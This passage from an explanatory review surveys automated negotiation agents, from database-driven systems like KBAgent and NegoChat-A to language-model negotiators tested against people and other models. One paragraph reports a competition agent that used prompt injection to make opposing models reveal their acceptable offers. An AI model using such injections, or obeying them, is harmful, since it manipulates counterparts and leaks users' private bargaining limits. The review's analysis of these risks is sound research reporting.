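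The paper's larger claim is that the results make the system an effective tool for training negotiators, but Lin and colleagues measured how many points the agent and its counterparts scored in two short talks. To test whether practice with the agent makes people better negotiators, they would have had to compare students who trained with it and students who did not, in later talks with someone else.

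## Learning from earlier negotiators and bargaining issue by issue

A person who makes only four offers gives an agent little to learn from, but other people may already have negotiated the same kind of deal. An agent with records of those talks can start with some idea of what people in that role usually ask for and accept. These are patterns across a group, so they can be wrong about the individual the agent is facing.

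### The KBAgent's database

Yinon Oshrat, Raz Lin and Sarit Kraus presented the KBAgent in 2009 as an extension of the QOAgent. It negotiates with each person once and uses a fairly small database of other people's negotiations to estimate how likely people are to accept a given offer and which offers they are likely to make.

The agent makes these estimates with *density estimation*, which turns a few observations into a smooth curve. The usual version places a small bell curve over each observed value and averages them:

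f(x) = (1 / (nh)) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the observed values, K is the bell curve and h is its width. The method suits small databases because the designer does not have to assume an overall shape for the estimated curve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier employers accepted offers worth 400, 420 and 450 points to them and rejected offers worth 300, 350 and 410. To estimate the chance that a new offer worth 415 will be accepted, the method gives each old offer a weight that shrinks with its distance from 415. With a width of 30 points, the acceptances have a total weight of about 2.4 and the rejections about 1.1, so the estimated chance is 69%. For an offer worth 350, it is 19%. A much larger width would make the two estimates nearly equal, while a much smaller one would make each depend on only one or two earlier employers.

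According to Peled and colleagues, the KBAgent relies on the assumption that people will accept a computer's offers if they resemble the offers people make to each other. This assumption is convenient because records of negotiations between people are the easiest to collect. But people often ask for more than they would settle for, so their offers may make them look more demanding than they are.

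The KBAgent ranks deals with the QOAgent's formula and proposes the top one first. It then makes concessions, which that formula did not provide for, by proposing deals that are worth less to itself and more to the person. As Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues explain in *NegoChat-A*, the agent uses the average score of offers that people accepted in the past to decide which deals to propose in each period. Its minimum score for accepting an offer changes over time and depends on the same data.

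Kraus reports that the KBAgent scored higher than the QOAgent and, unlike it, did significantly better than people in both roles. The survey gives no scores for these trials, but later experiments in the job domain do:

| Interface | Agent's role | Agent's score | Person's score | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menus | Employer | 484 | 398 | 16 |
| Chat, with a human translator | Employer | 438 | 385 | 16 |
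| Chat, with a program translating | Employer | 356 | 314 | 30 |
| Chat, with a program translating | Candidate | 410 | 362 | 27 |

In the QOAgent trials, students playing the employer averaged 411 points and the QOAgent averaged 437. The KBAgent averaged 484 when people negotiated using menus, well above both, although different students took part. Its score fell when people could type freely.

### From menus to chat

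The first two rows come from *Towards Automated Negotiation Agents that use Chat Interface*, in which Zuckerman, Segal-Halevi and colleagues tested whether the KBAgent's strategy would work in ordinary conversation. Sixteen students built their offers from drop-down lists, and another 16 typed messages. A hidden person translated each message into the agent's formal language, so software translation errors could not affect the result.

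The agent scored 46 points less in chat than with menus, while the students' scores did not differ significantly. Zuckerman and colleagues had expected menus to help the students at the agent's expense, because the menus listed the possible values in order and calculated what each offer was worth. They report p < 0.01 for the difference in the agent's scores, but their averages and standard deviations give about 0.03 for groups of 16. Chat sessions lasted 2.2 periods longer, which would have lowered an employer's score by only about 13 of the 46 points.

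Zuckerman and colleagues blame partial offers, such as proposing a nine-hour day and leaving everything else open. Students who negotiated by chat made about 2.4 partial offers per session, around 40% of all their offers, whereas those who used menus rarely made any. The KBAgent proposed only complete packages and had no strategy for building a deal from parts. Earlier economic research had also suggested that some people find a complete package too complex to negotiate at once.

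To test this explanation, Zuckerman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 new participants and blocked partial offers. Anyone who made one received a message asking for an offer on all six issues. The agent averaged 458 points with menus and 414 in chat. This difference was not significant, so they concluded that partial offers had caused the earlier loss.

The result does not support that conclusion. If partial offers had caused the loss, blocking them should have closed the gap, but it shrank only from 46 points to 44. The gap was no longer statistically significant because the groups were smaller and the scores varied more. People in chat may have found poorer trades without a menu to calculate points for them, which would fit their own slightly lower scores in both experiments.

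The evidence that people liked chat is stronger. In the first experiment, chat users rated their happiness with the result at 3.95 out of 5 and its fairness at 4, compared with 3.1 and 3.26 for menu users. Neither difference was significant once the researchers blocked partial offers. People may therefore value being able to settle one issue at a time even if it does not improve their score.

### How NegoChat builds a deal

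The group designed its next agent for piecemeal bargaining. Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues, in *NegoChat*, presented a first version in 2014, and NegoChat-A later added anchoring. The later version works as follows:

1. In each period, the agent finds the deal that the KBAgent would propose. It then collects every deal that is worth at least as much to itself and no more than 200 points less to the person. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this set the *search cluster*.
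2. It opens with a full offer, the deal in the cluster with the highest score for itself. This is the anchor.
3. If the person objects to only some of the terms, the agent treats the others as agreed. It puts the remaining issues in the order in which people usually discuss them.
4. It proposes a value for the next issue on the list, taken from the best deal for itself that is consistent with everything already agreed.
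5. If the person rejects that value, the agent discards the deals that combine it with the terms already agreed, and tries another value. If none is left, it reopens the last issue they settled.
6. When the person makes an offer, full or partial, the agent accepts if at least one deal in the cluster contains those values and all the agreed ones. Otherwise, it rejects the offer and proposes other values for the same issues.
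7. After 25 seconds of silence, it makes a new full offer as a fresh anchor.

The order of issues comes from aspiration adaptation theory, in which people pursue their most urgent goal first. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded 16 negotiations between pairs of Israelis and found that they usually discussed salary first, followed by the job description, pension, working hours, car and promotion. Americans used the same order. Egyptians began with the job description and left working hours until last.

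The search cluster lets the agent agree to one term while taking the whole contract into account. Suppose it is playing the candidate and the employer offers $12,000. The agent accepts only if it can still complete the contract with enough points overall. However, it does not look for links between issues, so it would not propose giving up the pension in return for a shorter day.

The cluster also makes the agent more demanding than the KBAgent. If the KBAgent's proposal is Pareto-efficient, every other deal in the cluster is worth the same or less to the person, by the agent's estimate. For example, if the KBAgent would propose a deal worth 450 points to itself and 400 to the employer, NegoChat-A could open with one worth 560 to itself and 210 to the employer. Rosenfeld and colleagues set the 200-point allowance arbitrarily, and it covers more than 40% of the employer's range of scores.

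They defend these inefficient deals by arguing that people may care about a particular term more than its points suggest. For example, an employer who dislikes company cars might accept a lower score to avoid providing one. But the agent does not check whether the person it is bargaining with has such a preference before it asks for more.

NegoChat-A also had to interpret typed messages. Its language program recognised 58 kinds of statement and, after training on 775 labelled sentences, interpreted 72% of sentences exactly right. It managed 54% in the main experiment, where some messages were about things it could not handle. The agent replied with sentences that people had typed during training, including their spelling mistakes and occasional arguments. It picked these arguments at random, as when it sent a message saying that a good salary was essential because working conditions affected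 the writer's effectiveness.

### Who gained from NegoChat's approach

Rosenfeld and colleagues randomly assigned Israeli participants, mostly students, to negotiate with either the KBAgent or NegoChat-A in the chat system. They give the total as 126, although their tables account for 123. The averages for all talks were:

| Agent's role | Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Joint score | Time in seconds |
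|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | KBAgent | 409.6 | 362.4 | 772.0 | 1,001 |
| Candidate | NegoChat-A | 464.3 | 333.1 | 797.4 | 623 |
| Employer | KBAgent | 355.7 | 314.3 | 670.0 | 1,243 |
| Employer | NegoChat-A | 407.0 | 331.5 | 738.5 | 953 |

NegoChat-A scored significantly higher than the KBAgent as the candidate (p = 0.033) and as the employer (p = 0.048). It was also much faster in both roles, though the reasons for its advantage differ.

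When NegoChat-A played the employer, its advantage over the KBAgent came mainly from having fewer failed talks. Three of its 33 talks ended without an agreement, compared with five of the KBAgent's 30. Among talks that reached agreement, NegoChat-A's lead was only 22 points and not significant (p = 0.19). People playing the candidate scored slightly higher against NegoChat-A than against the KBAgent when failed talks are included, but lower when only agreements are counted (344 points compared with 369).

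When NegoChat-A played the candidate, it got better terms than the KBAgent did, and the people playing the employer got worse ones. In talks that ended in agreement, NegoChat-A scored 485 points and the KBAgent 435, while the employer scored 342 against NegoChat-A and 378 against the KBAgent. Both differences were significant. Talks with NegoChat-A were about three periods shorter, which by itself should have raised the employer's score by about 18 points. Since that score was instead about 37 points lower, the agreed terms must have been worth about 55 points less to the employer.

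The same calculation shows that the contracts were less efficient. The joint score in these agreements rose by about 14 points, but the time saved was worth about 42 points to the two sides together, so without it the joint score would have fallen by nearly 30 points. One would expect this from an agent that considers inefficient deals as long as they favor itself.

Rosenfeld and colleagues designed the agent to maximise its own score, so they do not see the person's loss as a fault. That goal is reasonable for an agent that represents a user, but it would be a drawback in a mediator. The experiments compared NegoChat-A only with the KBAgent, so they do not directly show how it compares with a person in the same role.

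The evidence for anchoring is weak. In the candidate role, the original NegoChat averaged 452 points, a version with only an opening anchor averaged 467, and NegoChat-A averaged 470. None of these differences was significant. In talks that reached agreement, the original scored 481 and NegoChat-A 482. The anchor may have helped by preventing a few failures, but there is little sign that it produced better agreements.

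### SIGAL and the choice to disclose

The agents described so far had to infer people's preferences from their statements and offers. Peled and colleagues designed an agent called SIGAL for their revelation games, in which each side can disclose its private information before bargaining. They ran the games on Colored Trails, a computer game in which players trade colored chips. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of the same color. Reaching a goal square earns 100 points, and each unused chip is worth 5.

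Each player has two possible goals on the board, and only that player knows which one is real. Both players decide at the same time whether to reveal their real goal, and they cannot lie about it. One player then proposes an exchange of chips. If the other player rejects it, that player can make one counterproposal, and then the game ends.

SIGAL predicts whether a person will accept an offer with the formula

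P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

where u is a weighted sum of several features. The most important are what the person would gain (with a weight of 0.956) and how much more the proposer would gain than the person (−0.792). Others record whether each side revealed its goal and what the previous offer was worth to them. The negative weight means that raising the agent's gain makes acceptance less likely even if the person's own gain stays the same. The model therefore includes the dislike of unfair offers that score sheets leave out.

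Peled and colleagues fitted the weights to 44 games between people and 170 games between people and a program that played at random. The random program made offers that people seldom make, so the researchers could see how people responded to them. SIGAL then works backwards from the last round, where it multiplies the value of each possible offer by its chance of acceptance and chooses the offer with the highest product. In the first round, it also considers what will happen if the person refuses, assuming that the person will offer SIGAL as much as SIGAL offered them.

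In games with new participants, SIGAL gained an average of 111 points over the no-agreement result when it made the first proposal and 121 when it made the second. People in those positions gained 87 and 77, respectively. Only 2% of its games ended without a deal, compared with 27% of games between people.

SIGAL did this by offering people more without asking for less. In the final round, both SIGAL and people asked for about 125 points for themselves, but SIGAL's proposals gave the other side an average of 114 points, while people's gave 66. People accepted 87% of SIGAL's final proposals and only 14% of each other's. The equilibrium agent asked for 215 points in that round and offered 25. People would have had to accept about 51% of its proposals for them to earn as much on average as SIGAL's, but they refused most of them.

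Whether SIGAL revealed its goal mattered less than how it bargained. It gained 114 points when it revealed its goal and 118 when it did not, which was not a significant difference. But people who revealed their own goals gave SIGAL a chance to ask for more. On one board, a version that kept its goal secret asked for 125 points from people who had revealed theirs and 115 from those who had not. Even so, Peled and colleagues report in a 2014 journal article that people did significantly better against SIGAL than against other people in two settings.

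### Revealing information step by step

Real negotiators can usually disclose some facts and hold back others. In *An Agent Design for Repeated Negotiation and Information Revelation with People*, Peled, Gal and Kraus gave players this choice in a longer version of the game. Each player had 16 chips that the other could not see. In each of up to five rounds, players could reveal some of their chips, and they could offer only chips they had revealed.

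The agent for this game, MERN, learned from 97 earlier games. It was 71% accurate at predicting whether people would accept an offer, 72% at predicting which chips they would reveal, and 68% at predicting what they would propose. There were too many possible sequences of moves to search to the end, so MERN looked two moves ahead and estimated its final score from there.

MERN averaged 102 points, while people playing each other averaged 64. People who played against MERN averaged 86, so both sides gained. MERN reached its goal in 96% of games, compared with 60% for people.

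MERN's early offers favored itself. In one first-round proposal, it asked for chips that would give it a score of 115 and the person 25. In the fifth round, it proposed a deal worth 80 to itself and 125 to the person. People accepted only 19% of its proposals and 36% of those from other people, but its late concessions rescued games that might have failed. This strategy might work less well if people played MERN repeatedly, because they could learn to wait for the last round.

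Kraus's survey says that SIGAL revealed information gradually, but SIGAL could only reveal everything or nothing. The description fits MERN instead. Peled and colleagues say that gradual disclosure improved MERN's expected performance, but they did not test a version that revealed all its chips at once. The results therefore do not show how much of MERN's success came from gradual disclosure and how much from better offers.

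### Other agents that learned from past talks

Several other agents used past negotiations in simpler settings. *AutONA* (Byde, Yearworth and colleagues, 2003) describes a system from Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol, designed to reduce the cost of running a procurement department. The system estimated the likely price for each seller and quantity from prices in earlier experiments. Lin and Kraus report that it was not aggressive enough and left many negotiations unfinished, and that even after adjustment it did no better than people.

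The Cliff-Edge agent, by Ron Katz and Kraus, played one-off games such as the ultimatum game against a series of different people. To learn more from each response, it drew conclusions about offers it had not made. If someone accepted $4 out of $10, it assumed they would also have accepted $5, and if someone rejected $3, it assumed they would also have rejected $2. It offered the next person less after an acceptance and more after a rejection. According to Lin and Kraus, it earned more than people did on average, and a later version earned still more by keeping separate records for men and women. But it was designed for a single offer on a single issue, and its reasoning would be hard to apply to a six-issue contract, where offers often have no obvious order from lower to higher.

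Two other groups trained agents on people's choices in Colored Trails. Ficici and Pfeffer's agent performed about as well as people and left the other players with high scores. Gal and colleagues' agent predicted whether a person would accept a single proposed trade, and it did better than both people and an equilibrium agent. Lin and Kraus note that Ficici and Pfeffer's method needs enough human data for training and was limited to this game.

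### The cost of a new domain

The agents with the clearest successes against people needed the following human data:

| Agent | Data from people |
|---|---|
| KBAgent | a small database of earlier negotiations |
| NegoChat-A | the KBAgent's data, 16 pilot negotiations and 775 labelled sentences |
| SIGAL | 44 games between people and 170 against a random program |
| MERN | 97 games |

Gathering sentences from 22 people for NegoChat-A's language program cost about $30, and correcting its translations took five to ten hours. These are modest amounts for a laboratory, but a designer may have to repeat the work for every new kind of deal. Kraus acknowledges that moving SIGAL to a completely new setting would require a lot of work to collect data and adjust the model. Data on which pension terms employers accept would not help an agent bargain over fishing quotas. The QOAgent needed no such data,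 only a list of possible score functions.

Adapting an agent to a small change in the game takes less work. When Peled and colleagues shortened MERN's game from five rounds to two, MERN's average score fell from 102 points to 64. They then divided the old games into two-round segments and recalculated the features from these segments, which raised the average to 84 without any new data. People playing each other in the short game averaged 33.

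A new group of people may also require new data, even for the same contract. The Egyptian pilot produced a different order of issues, and Egyptian participants found an offer every 25 seconds too frequent. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest this may have been because the chat was in English. Israeli and Maryland students also differed in the fishing experiments, so data from one university may be a poor guide to the employers or buyers that an agent will meet in practice.

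Collecting more records does not fully solve the problem, because people change how they bargain in response to the agent. MERN's tough offers made people accept less often, and people in turn made it more generous and efficient proposals than they made to each other. A model based only on talks between people would miss such changes. SIGAL's random games reduced this problem by showing how people react to unusual offers, but could not show how people would react to SIGAL itself.

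Developers can now avoid some of this data collection by training agents against other programs. The agents in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* trained against a varied set of simulated opponents. When they negotiated with people, their joint results were comparable to those of people negotiating with each other. This kind of training replaces the records of past negotiators, but developers must still define the game's rules and scores.

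## Language-model negotiators and human counterparts

NegoChat-A's language program often misinterpreted what people typed. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can process almost any message without training on the domain and can write its own replies. An agent built on one can therefore learn about preferences from people's messages as well as their offers.

### Preferences in conversation

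A language-model negotiator can ask a job candidate whether salary or hours matter more. The candidate may also volunteer the answer, or hint at it by mentioning a child who finishes school at four. These statements add to the evidence from offers, and can be about terms that no offer has mentioned yet.

People can misstate their preferences with little risk. A candidate who does not care about the pension may call it vital, then pretend to concede it in return for a shorter day. A misleading offer is riskier, because the other side might accept it. Hints can also be misread, since a candidate who mentions having children may want a shorter day or just an earlier start.

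### Combining messages with offers

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, from April 2026, adds messages to Hindriks and Tykhonov's method, in which each hypothesis is a possible set of issue weights and value scores. A language model first reduces each message to a target and a stance, such as "prefer" or "oppose". The target can be an issue, an option, or a comparison between two issues or two options.

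The agent then needs the chance of seeing that signal under each hypothesis h. For a message that expresses a preference for issue x, this is

P(z | h) = wₓ / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

where z is the signal and the w's are the issue weights under h. This is the Luce number again, applied to issues instead of deals. If offer d comes with the message, Bayes' rule makes the agent's new belief in each hypothesis proportional to

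P(d | h) × P(z | h) × P(h)

Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about a candidate equally likely. Salary has a weight of 0.4 under the first and 0.1 under the second. If the candidate says that salary is important, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 80%. If the candidate's offer is also four times as likely under the first hypothesis, the probability rises to 94%. But if the offer is four times as likely under the second, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the probability returns to 50%.

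A false statement can therefore erase what the agent learned from a revealing offer. The method assumes that people's statements are broadly truthful, though its designers suggest that a later version could give less weight to statements that conflict with a person's offers. It also treats the message and the offer as separate evidence, so when someone asks for $20,000 and adds that they need a high salary, the agent counts much the same information in full twice.

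The designers tested the method with six copies of GPT-4.1 playing the parties to a dispute over a new sports facility. Of the 720 possible deals, only three were acceptable to all six parties. Another 18 were acceptable to five, including the two parties with a veto. The researchers ran 500 negotiations with each method:

| How the parties estimated preferences | Estimation error | All six agreed | At least five agreed |
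|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, from offers and messages | 159 | 62% | 89% |
| Bayesian, from offers only | 189 | 56% | 92% |
| Language model guessed the scores directly | 163 | 32% | 69% |
| No explicit estimates | – | 37% | 76% |

The error is the average squared difference between the lead party's estimates and the other parties' true scores. Messages reduced the typical error, measured as the square root of that average, from about 13.7 points to 12.6. The squared error for the environmental party fell from 324 to 201, but the squared error for the mayor rose from 112 to 159.

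The evidence that messages led to more agreements is weaker. The difference between 62% and 56% falls just short of significance (p ≈ 0.05), and the version that used messages did slightly worse on the looser measure. When only the lead party estimated preferences, all six agreed 46% of the time with messages and 45% without. Most of the improvement over plain GPT-4.1 came from using Bayes' rule to track offers, a method from 2008.

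The direct guesses were almost as accurate as the best method's estimates. But parties using the guesses reached a deal less often than parties that made no explicit estimates, so accurate estimates were evidently not enough.

### Telling an agent what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, from May 2026, examines this gap by giving agents their counterpart's preferences at the start. Two language-model agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, color, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Each agent has a private additive utility function, and the researchers drew new random weights for every negotiation. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

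An informed agent received a list that sorted the counterpart's preferences into critical, important and flexible, without the exact weights. The researchers ran 100 negotiations under each of four conditions, using the model Qwen3-235B, and repeated the work with DeepSeek-R1. The results for Qwen3 were:

| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint score | No deal |
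|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing the seller of what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The seller lost 0.044, though this loss is not quite significant (p ≈ 0.09). The seller was expected to benefit, because a seller who knows what the buyer wants should be able to find the contract that suits the seller best among those the buyer would accept. Informing only the buyer made little difference to either side.

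The averages in the table must leave out the failed talks, because the published standard errors are too small for averages that include 12 to 22 zeros. Among talks that ended in a deal, the joint score appears to rise with each step down the table. If each failure counts as zero for both sides, an informed seller averages 0.31, compared with 0.39 when neither side is informed, and the joint score falls from 0.95 to 0.87. Some of that fall may be due to chance, since the increase in failed talks is not significant either.

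The agents had noticed the information. The researchers used a language model to read the reasoning each agent wrote before its offers and list the preferences the agent attributed to its counterpart. By the middle of the talks, informed agents scored above roughly 0.7 on a measure of how often they named one of the counterpart's five main priorities and the right direction. Uninformed agents also did better than chance.

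To find out how the agents used this knowledge, the researchers compared each offer with the agent's previous one. They measured how far the new offer moved towards what the agent thought the counterpart wanted, and whether it also moved towards the agent's own main priorities. A good trade does both, as when a seller adds an extended warranty and raises the price. But when agents made a concession, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative. If only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

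Sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. Sellers therefore used a list of the buyer's priorities mainly to decide what to concede. When the two sides preferred different options on features such as the model or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a better price in return. Their final prices differed by less than $1,000 on average from those in deals where the buyer gave way.

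In 123 sedan sales, the final price closely followed the first price either side named and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. The researchers did not deliberately vary the opening prices, so this is a correlation, but it resembles the anchoring that negotiation researchers describe in people.

They also tried to fix the problem with a template that made an agent name one feature to concede and another to demand in return before each offer. Among informed pairs, the template did not bring contracts closer to Pareto efficiency, and the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, though the rise could be due to chance. In one transcript, the buyer proposed a sensible trade and the seller replied with another sensible trade that conflicted with it.

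Information did make contracts more efficient when pairs negotiated without the template. Informed pairs signed contracts that were an average distance of 0.053 from Pareto efficiency, compared with 0.084 for uninformed pairs, but the better-informed party did not gain from this.

The models here are weak at a calculation that ordinary software does well. Given additive scores and a rough idea of the other side's priorities, a program can list the possible contracts and pick out good trades, as even the QOAgent did. A designer could leave that step to a search program and use the language model to read and write the messages. Newer models may need less help, since both models in this study date from 2025.

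### Agents that search, tested on people

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* describes agents that rely on search and use no language. In the paper's version of Deal-or-No-Deal, two players divide a pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. The players take turns proposing splits, up to ten in all, and both score zero if they fail to agree.

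Before each move, a search agent runs a few hundred simulations of the rest of the game. For each one, a neural network first generates a guess at the other player's private values, based on the moves so far. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to choose a strategy the other player might be following, and plays on from there. Finally, it makes the move it explored most often. The agent therefore accounts for uncertainty about both what the other player wants and how they bargain.

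The designers produced the possible strategies by training agents. They started a pool with a player that moved at random, trained an agent to beat it, added that agent to the pool, and trained another against a mixture of the two. They repeated this with different settings until they had more than 100 agents, then chose four for a trial with people. A fifth agent had learned by playing against itself and did not use search.

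In the trial, 129 people recruited online played 547 games against the five agents, earning extra money for each point. Other participants played 483 games against each other. The average scores were:

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-taught, no search | 6.50 | 5.86 | 6.18 |
| Competitive, first version | 5.49 | 5.14 | 5.30 |
| Competitive, second version | 5.54 | 6.00 | 5.76 |
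| Cooperative | 6.17 | 6.71 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 | 6.69 |
| Two people | – | 6.93 | 6.93 |

People reached a deal in 99.8% of games with each other and 96.2% of games with the agents. None of the agents scored as much against people as people scored against each other. The fair agent came closest to matching the combined score from games between people, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. However, the person got most of the benefit.

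The two competitive agents were chosen for the trial because they scored highest against other trained agents, but they scored lowest against people. The agent that did no search and kept no explicit model of its opponent scored highest, although its lead over the cooperative and fair agents could be due to chance. The trial therefore provides no evidence that modeling the opponent raised an agent's own score.

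The agents' goals may matter more than their models. During the search, the cooperative and fair agents valued each outcome by multiplying the two players' scores, which favors balanced deals. The second competitive agent used only its own score. The paper's main account of the trial does not mention whether players knew they were facing programs.

### GPT-5.4 and human bargainers

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Osaka in March 2026 in which participants did know. The 78 participants were in three groups of 26. One group bargained with each other and the other two with GPT-5.4. Each person played ten rounds, moving first or second at random.

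The players had to split 100 points and could make at most three proposals between them. Each rejection reduced the value of the first mover's points by 40% and the second mover's by 60%. If both players cared only about points, the first mover could demand everything in the last stage. One stage earlier, the second mover would therefore have to offer 60 points and keep 40, which the delay would reduce to 16. So the first mover should open by offering 16 points, and the second mover should accept.

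In the third group, the points that GPT-5.4 won might go to another participant. The computer drew one round for each person's payment, and half the time it paid them what a copy of GPT-5.4 had earned in the same role against someone else. The results were:

| | Two people | Person and GPT-5.4 | Person and GPT-5.4, whose points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the first offer | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
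| Never agreed | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Person's score when moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Person's score when moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered each other, and they earned about five points more when they moved first against it. Almost none offered as little as 16.

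GPT-5.4 did not play the equilibrium either. It offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 openings, close to the average that people offered each other, and offered 16 only once. In the second group, people accepted 112 of its 130 opening offers. Those acceptances alone gave it an average of more than 51 points as first mover, about what people earned in that position against other people.

As second mover, the model turned down about one in six of people's opening offers. In 40 of the 41 cases, it then proposed a split that, after the delay, would give it less than the offer it had refused. On average it asked for about 41 points, which were worth around 17 by then. People often did the same, and Fu and colleagues interpret such refusals as a response to unfairness.

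People were about as willing to accept an uneven offer from GPT-5.4 as from a person. Sanfey's participants had been more willing to accept uneven offers from computers than from people, but those offers were much lower. GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40%, so this experiment hardly tested very low offers. Fu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. It is therefore unclear whether an agent can get people to accept harsher offers by identifying itself as a machine.

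The third group is the closest to an agent bargaining for a user, because a person could benefit from what the machine won. Participants accepted nearly all of this agent's uneven offers, although one might expect people to resent its demands more. Fu and colleagues suggest that rejecting an offer felt different when it could take money from someone else. Rejecting an offer also had less effect on these participants' own pay, since half the time their payment did not depend on their own score. That should have made them more willing to reject offers, so it cannot easily explain why they rejected so few.

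The evidence for this effect is weaker than the reported p < 0.001 suggests. The test treats about 130 decisions in each group as independent, although only 26 people made them. People in the second group rejected 18 uneven opening offers and those in the third rejected three, so a few stubborn people could account for much of the difference.

Dividing 100 points is also much simpler than agreeing on a contract, because there are no trades to find and no private preferences to learn. Fu and colleagues describe a richer experiment by Chen and Huang (2026), in which people playing retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language-model suppliers. In most conditions, the results resembled those of negotiations between people. The models got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

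### Tough and friendly chatbots

A designer can easily change a language-model negotiator's manner by writing different instructions. *Brave new procurement deals* reports three experiments in which people played suppliers and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. Business students took part in two experiments and professional negotiators in the third. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be either competitive or collaborative.

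The competitive chatbot got larger discounts and better payment terms, and it finished sooner. But suppliers trusted the collaborative one more, were happier with the result and were keener to deal with it again. A company that buys from a supplier once might prefer the competitive chatbot, while one that depends on the supplier for years could lose more from the damaged relationship than it gains from the discount. The experiments measured how much suppliers said they wanted to deal with the chatbot again, which is only an indication of what they would do at the next contract.

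### Language models bargaining with each other

Far more evidence comes from negotiations between models, which are easy to run in large numbers, than from negotiations between models and people. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then bargained with each other in 180,098 negotiations over prices, rental contracts and job contracts. Because no people bargained, the results do not measure how well these agents would do against them.

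GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance on scales from 0 to 100. Across all talks, warm agents earned more points than cold ones, and their counterparts were more satisfied. Warm agents earned fewer points in talks that ended in a deal, but they earned more overall because they reached deals more often and an impasse earned them little or nothing. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached an impasse more often.

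The transcripts suggest why. Warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language, all of which were associated with more deals and higher joint value. Questions could help by revealing what the other side wants, which makes trades easier to find. Long conversations, which were more common with dominant agents, were associated with impasse.

These are correlations between features the participants chose and the results that followed. Someone who asks for a warm agent may also write better instructions in other ways, and a conversation may run long because the two sides started far apart. The satisfaction scores also came from models. In a validation study, they correlated with people's ratings at 0.576, so they accounted for about a third of the variation in those ratings.

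Some evidence suggests that not all of the findings would carry over to people. The competitive chatbot in the procurement experiments finished its talks with human suppliers sooner, while dominant agents in the competition had longer conversations with other models. Competitive and dominant instructions are not quite the same, but the contrast is a reason for caution. The Deal-or-No-Deal agents that had done best against other programs also did poorly against people.

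Some tactics, such as *prompt injection*, work only on machines. Prompt injection means placing instructions to the opposing model in an ordinary message. One of the agents most successful at claiming value used it to get its counterparts to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. When they then proposed something worse, it replied, "How am I supposed to do that?" The agent ranked in the bottom 12% for its counterparts' satisfaction.

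A person would be unlikely to fall for this trick but could easily use it against an agent. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that AI agents can prepare more thoroughly than people but that others can easily trick them into giving away private information. Bargaining in free text therefore exposes the user's preferences as well as the counterpart's. A designer could reduce the risk by storing the user's lowest acceptable terms in separate software that checks each deal, so the language model has no exact limit to reveal.

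Other studies have people and models play the same game separately. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares 216 people, who traded chips in groups of three, with groups of language models that then played from the same starting positions. A model that does well with other models may still misjudge a person.

The instructions also make it hard to attribute a result to the model alone. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of 2,160 supply-chain negotiations between agents based on nine models, warns that how the agents divided the gains reflects their shared prompts as well as any bias of their own. In the marketplace experiment in *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote the instructions for agents that bargained for them. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, and who had written the instructions often mattered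 more than the information or code the agents shared.

Users may not notice when their agent gets them a worse deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a pilot in which models traded volunteers' real belongings on their behalf, some participants were represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, and others by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants with Opus got better deals, but in a survey afterwards, those with Haiku showed no sign of noticing their disadvantage.

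## Asking the user about preferences during the negotiation

An agent that is unsure what its user wants must decide which questions (*elicitation queries*) are worth bothering the user with and when to ask them.

An agent that questions the user during the negotiation, instead of asking everything beforehand, can skip contracts that the other side has ruled out. In the job domain, for example, 432 of the 1,296 possible contracts pay $20,000 a month. If the employer soon rules out that salary, a candidate who has already compared dozens of those contracts did so needlessly. The agent can also ask about contracts that the employer has just proposed, since it knows it could get those.

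Asking during the talks also has drawbacks. The user has to be available, and where a period lasts two minutes, a slow answer may lose points. Baarslag and Gerding's 2015 model, which was built for questions during the talks, includes a penalty for bothering the user with each question but not for the delay.

### When a question is worth its cost

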